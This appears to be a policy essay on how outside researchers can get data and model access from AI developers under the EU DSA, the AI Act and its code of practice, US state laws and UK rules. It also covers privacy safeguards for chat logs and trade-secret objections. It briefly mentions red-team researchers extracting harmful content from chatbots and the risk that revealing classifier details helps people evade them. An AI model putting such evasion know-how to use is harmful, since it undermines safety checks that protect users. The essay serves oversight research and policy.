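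The strongest part of the application is probably its proof that the data is necessary. The published figures have no error rates, and researchers can't reliably estimate how often real users receive a bad reply from invented conversations or donated chats. Public data contains almost nothing on the subject.

The coordinator might still doubt that these conversations belong to the designated service. A user might describe their despair for an hour and then ask for the number of a crisis line, and perhaps only that last question would make ChatGPT search the web. On the narrow reading, the team could study whether the number was correct but not how ChatGPT had responded during the hour before. The team could prepare for this by arguing in its application that the chat function is a related system, and by using the markers to report results separately for answers with and without a search.

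If the coordinator accepted that argument and sent a reasoned request, OpenAI could not use an amendment request to reopen the question of scope, because the only permitted grounds are missing data, security and confidentiality. But OpenAI could take the dispute to court. Pinsent Masons mentions cases in which Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations.

OpenAI would probably use the permitted grounds to object to revealing how its classifier works, since people could use the details to get around it. It could also call users' chats confidential. It might instead offer the weekly totals without any conversations. The coordinator should reject this, because the totals would come from the same classifier whose errors the team wants to measure. A better compromise would be to keep the exact threshold secret and let OpenAI's staff draw the samples under the team's rules.

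OpenAI might also truthfully say that it no longer has the older conversations. It announced the 65% figure in 2025, and Lorente and Gardhouse report that it keeps temporary chats for 30 days and other chats for periods that depend on the purpose and the user's settings. The team would do better to study a model change that happens after January 2027. If the team applied in mid-January 2027, the coordinator's decision would normally be due around mid-May, and an amendment request could add another month. By then, OpenAI might well have replaced the model again.

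### Which chatbots the DSA leaves out

A chatbot can also come under the DSA if it is part of a service the Commission has already designated. The Commission indicated in October 2025 that large AI models could be covered if a company built them into such a service, according to Agence Europe. Researchers can therefore request data about AI Overviews in Google Search, Grok on X, or Meta's assistant on Instagram. They can request data about a separate app that uses the same model only if the Commission has designated that app or regards it as a related system.

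More designations are likely. Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to follow once they have enough users, and Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises companies to start preparing risk assessments now. But the Commission does not seem to have designated another chatbot between September and early December 2026, so for now a researcher could request data about distressed users of ChatGPT but not of Claude.

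If vetted researchers find serious problems in ChatGPT, its competitors may look safer only because nobody could examine their records. OpenAI would have reason to complain. The fairest remedy would be for the Commission to designate competing services as soon as they qualify.

A threshold based on user numbers also works badly for some of the gravest risks. A model such as Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to organisations that apply for it, will never have 45 million monthly users in the EU, however dangerous its misuse might be.

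## What access do laws written for AI give outside researchers?

The EU AI Act can reach models that the DSA misses, because its strictest rules depend on a model's abilities rather than its number of users. The Act presumes that a model poses what it calls systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer then has to assess and reduce the risk, even if the model has only a few hundred customers. The European Commission can demand almost anything it needs from a developer, but the Act has no equivalent of the DSA's vetted researcher, so a university team has no procedure for requesting the same material. The American state laws on frontier AI leave academics in much the same position.

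### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can request documents, obtain access to models and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

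Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask developers for the documents the Act requires them to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies.

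The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if a company's answers are not enough to judge its compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk as the AI Act defines it. The law's text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, mentions access through an API and to source code. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go much further. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's employees have.

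This access is at least as deep as the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues called experimental. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Under the DSA, however, a company that runs a secure environment for researchers may keep logs of their work.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, which is the most direct way under the Act for an academic to examine a closed one. But the Commission sets the question and chooses the experts, whether through an open call, from a standing list or from its own scientific panel. The experts have to keep business secrets confidential, so they presumably could not publish much of what they saw without the Commission's agreement.

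When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months and any shared owners, staff or resources. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission can still consider many of the most experienced people, because evaluators such as METR learned the work under agreements with developers. A company can object to an expert, but it can get one removed only with clear proof that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

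The scientific panel has up to 60 members, who may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their two-year terms, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation. It can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs. This is the closest the Act comes to letting outside scientists start an inquiry, although the Commission can refuse.

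### The code of practice and outside evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives outsiders a larger role than the Act does. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their legal duties, while other companies must do so another way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits companies to having independent external evaluators test a model before release for systemic risks as the AI Act defines them. The evaluators must get "adequate" access, which can include activations, raw output scores, reasoning traces and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, past test results, and enough time, computing power and engineering help. The company may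 not store or analyse their test runs without permission. But much of the list applies only "as appropriate", so a company could argue that black-box access is enough.

A company can release a model without external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or one that has already been through the code's full risk assessment. The company makes this comparison itself. The new model must not score higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk, and the company must not know of any other difference that would materially add to it. A new flagship model should rarely qualify, since companies usually release one because it scores higher. Smaller, cheaper models are more likely to qualify.

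The code also excuses a company that searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. Its example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the lack of evaluators to the AI Office. This is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce. However, a company could offer terms so poor that no qualified evaluator accepts, and still be excused.

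Once a model is on the market, the code comes closer to researcher access. Unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, signatories have to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market;
- its reasoning traces;
- the version with the fewest safeguards.

A university team could apply for this, but as with public data under the DSA, the company decides who gets in, using criteria it writes and publishes. Those it admits are fairly well protected, since the company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure procedure and avoid causing harm, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

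Under the code, the AI Office receives each company's report on a new model with only the redactions that national security laws require. The company has to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk under the AI Act.

In 2025 companies gave evaluators considerably less access than the code lists. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared eight developers in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), relying partly on the developers' own survey answers. Google gave one evaluator three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety filters were off, but the access was only black-box. Google did not name its evaluators, and its own staff wrote the reports. xAI reported more than five weeks of access, also for unnamed evaluators. The comparison lists no external testing for Meta's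 Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Several of these models came out before the code, so the comparison works better as a baseline than as a test of compliance.

The AI Office is still deciding who counts as a suitable evaluator. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's report on the meeting, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, warns that the views it sets out may change.

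In January 2027 the AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with employee-like access, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks which records they should see, what they should be free to publish, and on what grounds a company might redact or delay their reports. The code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so if embedded evaluation becomes the state of the art, the AI Office could start to expect every signatory to provide the access Anthropic has so far offered voluntarily.

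### Summaries of training content

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. This self-report is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, but it is also useful early evidence on whether a legal duty produces better self-reports than the voluntary codes did. The AI Office published a template in July 2025, and the duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. For models already on the market before that date, companies have until August 2027.

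For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found four. They also assessed a Microsoft document that resembled the template but lacked the official title. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

They scored each document on up to 242 questions, leaving out any that did not apply. An answer earned 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 otherwise, and important questions carried more weight. The transparency score covered whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score covered whether readers could easily find and understand it.

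| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% | Some irrelevant information |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% | Referred readers to other documents for its public data sources |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% | No contact details for the company; no version information |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% | A missing field on synthetic data; difficult to save a copy |
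| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% | Whole sections missing, including the one on user data |

When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The four proper summaries show that even small organisations can complete the template, but they came from developers with relatively little to hide. Bria, for instance, says it trained only on licensed data, and the template has few questions about such data.

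A tidy but false summary could have scored well, as with the grades for the disinformation code. The missing summaries don't prove that the large developers broke the law, since the deadline for some of their models was 2027. But the duty already applied to new models, and Blankvoort and colleagues note that many major developers had released some. Enforcement began seven months after the search, so developers may have published more summaries since.

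### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All the companies covered must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The summaries and incident reports sent to the office are exempt from California's public records law.

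SB 53 gives outsiders no right to check developers' safety claims. A large developer has to disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but doesn't have to give them any particular access. An earlier version would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. To prove a case, the attorney general would presumably need the company's internal records, perhaps after a tip from an employee protected by the law's whistleblower rules. The attorney general could therefore test a safety claim in court, but probably only after someone had become suspicious of it.

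New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Researchers will be able to read what the companies and the office publish, but the law gives them no right to see the evidence behind it.

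Congress has not passed a comparable law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. Evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Universities and small non-profits could then become evaluators more easily, but the government would lose one way to screen out evaluators who are unqualified or too close to a developer. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. If the final wording displaced SB 53, researchers could lose some of the disclosures they have now.

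The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would put the federal government in charge of testing. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy material such as code and model weights on request. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

### The UK's power over online-safety data

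The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a step towards something like the DSA's vetted access. It lets ministers make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Researchers get no data under the Act until ministers make those regulations, which have to set out who may apply, what they can see and how the rules will be enforced.

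Ofcom, the online safety regulator, set out three options for researcher access in a July 2025 report. The government could clarify the existing law, create new duties with a regulator as a backstop, or have an independent intermediary manage access. An intermediary could be especially useful for sensitive data, since neither the company nor the researchers would control access.

The power covers services regulated under the Online Safety Act, so it raises much the same question about chatbots as the DSA does. Ofcom told companies in November 2024 that the Act applies to AI tools that search several websites and to services where users can share AI-made content with each other. The Act less clearly covers private conversations with a chatbot that has neither feature. The UK AI Security Institute examines frontier models, but it depends on agreements with developers because it has no regulation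 to enforce.

### Protection without data

A safe harbour is a more modest remedy that protects researchers who act in good faith from account bans and lawsuits but gives them no new data. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who follow rules on disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for testing that usually looks like abuse.

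Researchers who test a model risk being banned from it. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the artist Reid Southen's account while he was investigating whether its model reproduced copyrighted film scenes. Researchers may also worry about the US law against bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. In 2024 they asked for an exemption for testing AI models, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because it thought their problems came from companies' terms of service rather than from that law.

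A safe harbour would help teams like Steel and colleagues, who tried to extract harmful content from chatbots through ordinary accounts. It would place little burden on companies, because the researchers see only what any customer can see. The main difficulty is that criminals can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or giving banned users an independent appeal. Either would probably stop most false claims, although researchers without an institution might struggle to find anyone to vouch for them.

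The EU code's ban on retaliation is a safe harbour for evaluators to whom a company has given access. But researchers who use an ordinary account because the company refused them access may need the protection more. A safe harbour would not help a researcher find out how many suicidal users received a bad answer, because only the company has those records.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who is admitted | Who chooses them | What they see | Who enforces |
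|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | The Digital Services Coordinator | Data from designated services, including non-public data | The coordinator and the Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office and experts it appoints | The Commission | Potentially everything employees see, including weights | The Commission |
| EU code of practice | External evaluators | The company, by published criteria for released models | "Adequate" access to the model and information about it | The AI Office, through the Act |
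| California's SB 53 | Nobody outside government | Not applicable | The public: frameworks and summaries. The state: incident and risk reports | The attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nobody outside government | Not applicable | The public: frameworks. The state: incident reports | The attorney general and the new state office |
| UK online-safety power | Independent researchers, once regulations exist | The regulations will decide | Information from regulated online services | The regulations will decide |
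| Safe harbour | Anyone who tests in good faith | Themselves, or a body that vouches for them | What any customer sees | The company, or courts if it is law |

People appointed by a government get the deepest access, and under the AI Act they can see far more than a vetted researcher can under the DSA. Only the DSA lets academics apply to a public authority on their own initiative, though the UK may later allow this too. Neither the DSA nor the possible UK scheme clearly covers unreleased models.

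### Regulators or academics?

There is a good case for giving access to regulators and auditors instead of academics. A regulator can demand more documents when the first set looks incomplete and can order a company to fix a problem, while an academic can only publish a paper about it. Secrets are easier to protect when few people have access, and an auditor who returns every year can learn how the company works. Academics may also prefer questions that make interesting papers over necessary routine checks.

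However, regulators may not have enough staff to use their broad powers on more than a few models a year. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called in 2025 for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They also warned that nobody in the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

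Even a well-staffed regulator would mostly look for breaches of its own law. Researchers ask other questions and sometimes notice things by accident, as Fabio Giglietto did when he compared two sets of Facebook figures. They can also check the regulator's work, which matters if governments press it to go easy on certain companies. At a workshop described by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence argued that outside evaluators can bring more depth, breadth and independence than companies that "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring an auditor solves only part of that problem, because the auditor is still paid by the company it checks.

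The argument for excluding academics is strongest for model weights and unreleased models, where a leak could do serious damage and a regulator can use its powers before release. It is much weaker for incident statistics, old test results or a sample of anonymised records, which could help many researchers at lower risk. The EU could give researchers a right to apply for such material by adding a vetting procedure like the DSA's to the AI Act. Until then, the Commission could appoint academics to more of its evaluations and publish as much of their findings as confidentiality allows.

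## Can researchers study chatbot conversations without exposing users?

Anyone outside OpenAI who wanted to check how ChatGPT responds to people thinking about suicide would have to read what some of those people wrote. The privacy objection is that outsiders should never see such conversations, however useful the research.

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, affairs and legal troubles. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) listed intimate letters to a partner and questions about immigration status and personal finances among the everyday uses of ChatGPT. The company has also warned that chat logs often run to more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords, according to The Decoder. Users wrote these messages to get help, and nobody asked them to take part in a study. They may also have described a child or a former partner who has never used a chatbot.

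The harm from a leak would be permanent, since a person can't change a leaked diagnosis the way they can change a leaked password. A leak would also do the most harm to the users safety researchers most want to study. If people expect strangers to read their chats, some will stop confiding in chatbots, perhaps including people who have told nobody else how bad they feel.

A conversation can still identify someone after names are removed. Software can delete phone numbers fairly reliably, but it can't easily tell which ordinary details would identify a person in combination. A teacher in a small town who mentions a rare disease and a recent divorce may be recognisable to many people there. Deleting every detail of that kind would protect the teacher but might leave nothing worth studying.

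The objection is serious, even though companies have their own reasons for making it. But keeping researchers out would not necessarily keep chats private. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If they are right, people outside OpenAI already read chats under rules users don't know about.

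### AOL and Cambridge Analytica

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced each user's name with a number, so anyone could still see all of one person's searches together. Two New York Times reporters looked at the searches of user 4417749, which included landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and several people with the surname Arnold. They soon traced them to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed they were hers. AOL withdrew the data within days, but other people had already copied it.

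A chat of several thousand words could give a determined reader far more clues to the user's identity than a search query of a few words.

The data in the Cambridge Analytica case already identified the users. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, made a personality quiz that about 270,000 Facebook users installed. At the time, Facebook also allowed apps to collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that the quiz might have affected up to 87 million people. Kogan's company broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The users' friends had not given even the limited consent that the quiz takers had.

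These cases call for different safeguards. AOL published its data openly, whereas a secure processing environment would have limited access to approved researchers. Kogan had permission to collect data but received copies he could pass on, so vetting him would not have been enough without control over those copies. Neither AOL nor Facebook seriously tried to control what happened to the data after release. The cases are good arguments against careless sharing but weaker ones against the DSA's procedure, which combines vetting with secure environments.

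### What EU data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone who could reasonably be identified. Replacing names with numbers does not usually exempt the data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying people. A researcher with full conversations could not safely rely on that ruling, because the text itself may contain clues to people's identities.

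The company and the researcher each need a legal basis for handling the data. Either could rely on users' consent, but a company that receives a reasoned request could instead rely on its legal duty to answer it, and a public university can often rely on its research being a task in the public interest. So the research can be legal even if users never agreed to be studied, though their lack of consent may still be a good ethical objection.

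Chats contain a lot of information about health, sex lives, religion and political opinions. The GDPR treats such data more strictly, banning its use unless an exception applies. One possible exception is explicit consent. Another is scientific research with a basis in EU or national law, if that law is proportionate and protects the people concerned. National research laws differ, so the same project could face different conditions in Ireland and Germany.

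Researchers also have to:

- use no more personal data than the project needs, and none if anonymous data would do;
- tell people about the research, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort;
- assess the dangers to people in advance if the project is likely to put their rights at high risk;
- respect objections from individuals, unless the research is necessary for a task in the public interest;
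- meet extra conditions before sending data to a country without equivalent protection.

The last duty matters because universities anywhere in the world can apply under the DSA. An earlier draft of the delegated act required coordinators to ask a data protection authority for advice, but the final version made this optional. Van de Kerkhof considers the change a risk when data leaves the EU, though he acknowledges that the authorities are already overburdened.

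The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, might have settled some of these questions in its final guidance on how the DSA and the GDPR fit together, adopted on September 17, 2026. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) has sections on illegal content, advertising, recommendation systems, minors and risk assessments, but none on researcher access. Its table of contents lists the GDPR's Article 40, on codes of conduct, but not the DSA's Article 40, which covers researcher access.

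The EDPB deliberately left out Article 40 of the DSA. When respondents to its consultation pointed out that the draft gave no guidance on the article, the Board replied that it would deal with the subject separately. The guidelines do call on data protection authorities and Digital Services Coordinators to consult each other when a company's conduct comes under both laws. But if the separate guidance isn't ready by January 2027, Coimisiún na Meán may have to decide the first applications for ChatGPT data without it, and would then have good reason to be slow.

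### What each safeguard hides

Every common safeguard protects users by withholding some information from researchers, but a project often needs only certain kinds of information.

| Safeguard | How it protects users | What it hides from the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | The company releases totals instead of conversations | Whether the company counted correctly; very small groups |
| De-identification | Software removes or masks names, addresses and similar details | Context that the software removed, such as a user's age or town |
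| Secure environment | Researchers can analyse the data but not take it away | Possibly nothing in the text, but they can't freely combine it with other data |
| Automated summaries | A model reads the conversations and people see only its summaries | Exact wording, rare cases and the model's own mistakes |
| Donated conversations | Only users who agree take part | Everyone who does not donate; the company's internal labels |

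De-identification can remove the detail that makes an answer dangerous. The same advice on drinking might be acceptable for a man of 40 and harmful for a boy of 14, but the two conversations could look identical after software has deleted the ages. Replacing an exact age with a range, such as 13 to 15, would often prevent this. Place names are harder to handle, because a researcher may need the user's country to check whether the chatbot gave the right crisis number, but doesn't need the town.

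Automated summaries let a developer describe millions of chats without its staff reading them. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, has a model summarise each conversation without personal details, then groups similar summaries and discards groups too small to be safely anonymous. This method is good for learning what people use a chatbot for, but it doesn't reliably show whether the chatbot detected a user's hint about suicide, because a model that misses the hint may also leave it out of the summary. Discarding small groups could also lose the few conversations in a large sample that broke the company's rules.

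Donation is the only safeguard here that leaves out every user who doesn't want to take part. ChatGPT users can download their chat histories, so researchers don't need OpenAI's cooperation to collect them, and donors can remove conversations they want to keep private. But donors can't consent for the other people they mention. The files also don't show whether OpenAI's classifier flagged a conversation, which researchers would need to know to test OpenAI's figures.

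The number of donors needed is another problem. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, if 10,000 typical users each donated a week of chats, only about 15 of them would show such signs. Finding 400 would take around 267,000 donors, or twice as many if people in distress were half as likely to donate. Collecting longer chat histories would reduce the number of donors needed, but each donor would give up more privacy.

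### Adding noise to the totals

Totals can reveal information about individuals too. A company might report 21 flagged users in a small town, then 20 after one resident closes an account. If nothing else has changed, anyone who knows who closed the account can work out that this person had been flagged.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each result before the company releases it. The noise has to be large enough that nobody can learn much from the presence or absence of one person. A number called the privacy parameter, usually written as ε (epsilon), controls how strong the protection is, and smaller values mean more privacy. For any set of possible results:

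probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

With ε = 0.1, including or leaving out someone's data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105.

The most common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If each user can add at most one to a count, the size of the noise is:

scale = 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

standard deviation = √2 × 10, or about 14

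The noise is the same size whether the true count is large or small, so it has very different effects:

| True count | Standard deviation of the noise, as a share of the count | Range that contains 95% of the released figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Under 1% | 1,470 to 1,530 |
| 200 | About 7% | 170 to 230 |
| 20 | About 70% | −10 to 50 |

A count of 1,500 flagged users is still usable, but a count of 20, which might be the flagged teenagers who speak one of the EU's smaller languages, is nearly useless because researchers could not tell whether it had doubled or halved the following month. Raising ε to 1 would cut the standard deviation to about 1.4, but it would give users much weaker protection.

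Asking for many results also weakens privacy, because the same person might appear in all 52 of a year's weekly counts and the effects add up. If the company wanted to keep the total ε at 0.1 and divided it equally, each week would get about 0.002. The standard deviation of the noise would rise to about 735, nearly half of a weekly count of 1,500. Splitting a single week's users by age does not add to the privacy loss, because each user falls into only one age group, but it produces smaller groups.

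Differential privacy also can't correct an inaccurate count. If 1,500 users are flagged, hundreds of them might be false alarms, a much larger error than noise of 14. Facebook added this kind of noise to its dataset of shared links, but the dataset was still missing about half of the company's US users.

The method is therefore better suited to publishing results than to checking them. Researchers could read a sample of conversations in a secure environment, work out the classifier's error rates, and add noise only to the figures they publish.

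### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright lawsuit has applied some of these safeguards on a larger scale than any academic project is likely to need. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI models, and other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs asked for users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

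In May 2025 the news organisations proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later reduced this to 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

The two sides then disagreed about the terms of their agreement. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that concerned the plaintiffs' articles, while the plaintiffs wanted all 20 million. On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the plaintiffs. She wrote in *Order* that OpenAI had not explained why two safeguards were inadequate: its own "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs and the case's protective order, which restricts the use of evidence.

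OpenAI took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The plaintiffs had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI called the order one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a US federal district court had ever approved. It also cited the AOL case, adding that the reporters who found Thelma Arnold had worked for the Times.

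The News Plaintiffs (2025) dismissed OpenAI's privacy concern as "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. But Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) also objected to the disclosure, complaining that nobody had asked or notified the users, though it mistook 20 million conversations for 20 million people.

Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that he considered sufficient together: cutting the sample from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and the protective order. He also accepted that conversations without news articles could be relevant because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation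 Logs in Discovery*, Stein thought users had a weaker privacy interest than the people in that case because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to OpenAI. The distinction from wiretapping is fair, but many users would be surprised to learn that confiding in a chatbot weakens their claim to privacy.

OpenAI had already delivered the logs in December, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. The News Plaintiffs (2026) quote Wang as calling the result "unusable" at a January hearing. She calculated that this averaged over a thousand redactions per log. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22, but the plaintiffs complained that it still hid some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles. They also said that OpenAI had all along held another 78 million conversations it had already de-identified.

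The plaintiffs also object to the sample. They say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In July 2026 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the news organisations of invading the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August OpenAI said the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex.

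OpenAI says it has complied with the order. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes tight access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide the main issues without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

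An American court's decision about evidence does not bind an Irish regulator applying the DSA and the GDPR, but the dispute over search terms is relevant to research. If the company runs the search, the other side can't easily check what the search missed. Researchers would have the same difficulty if OpenAI gave them only the conversations its classifier had flagged.

The lawsuit also shows how access can conflict with users' right to delete their chats. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI fought the order and says it has since restored users' control. Researchers should probably accept the loss of deleted chats, even though people may be especially likely to delete the conversations most useful for studying distress.

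A research project can be far less intrusive than the lawsuit. The imagined study of ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users needed 800 conversations, while the court's sample contained 20 million. After software had removed the obvious identifiers, a person could check each of the 800 for remaining clues to who the users are, which would be impractical with 20 million. A few clinicians could then read them in a secure environment. These would be among the most sensitive chats on the service, and some risk would remain, but the possible benefit to other users in distress seems to justify it.

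The case for access is weaker when researchers want to find people the classifier missed. Those people are so rare among unflagged users that nearly everyone whose chats the clinicians read would lose some privacy for nothing. A second model, chosen by the researchers, could screen the unflagged chats first and pass on only the worrying ones. The clinicians would then read far fewer private conversations, but they would never see the cases that both models missed.

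## Do trade secrets and security justify keeping researchers out?

Besides privacy, developers say they keep their records closed because competitors could copy their methods and criminals or foreign governments could get hold of something dangerous. In October 2026, Anthropic said that some of the safety information it shows evaluators but won't publish could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These objections need separate answers because a rival learning how Anthropic trains its models would mostly hurt Anthropic, while stolen weights for a model that can help design a pathogen could hurt anyone.

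### What counts as a trade secret

American and EU law define a trade secret in much the same way. The information must be secret, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law forbids others to obtain or use it improperly, for example by bribing an employee, but a rival who works out the same thing independently may use it.

Calling information a trade secret does not by itself settle who may see it. Under the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, companies must still give the authorities any information that other laws require. US federal law protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to officials, even if the report contains a trade secret.

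Training methods fit the definition of a trade secret best. A developer may run many expensive experiments to find a good data mixture (the proportions of code, books, web pages and other sources in its training data), and a rival who learned the mixture could use it immediately. Plans for computing power plausibly qualify too, because outsiders could use them to estimate when the next model will arrive and how badly the company needs chips.

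Incident counts have a much weaker claim to trade secret protection. Nobody can build a better model by learning that a competitor's filters failed 40 times in March. The company might lose customers if it published the number, but only because they would learn something they had good reason to want to know. Test results are harder to classify. Developers publish good scores, so they can hardly claim that all scores are secret, although a detailed breakdown might show a rival where to concentrate its efforts. Test questions deserve protection for a different reason. If they leak, future models may train on them, and the test becomes useless.

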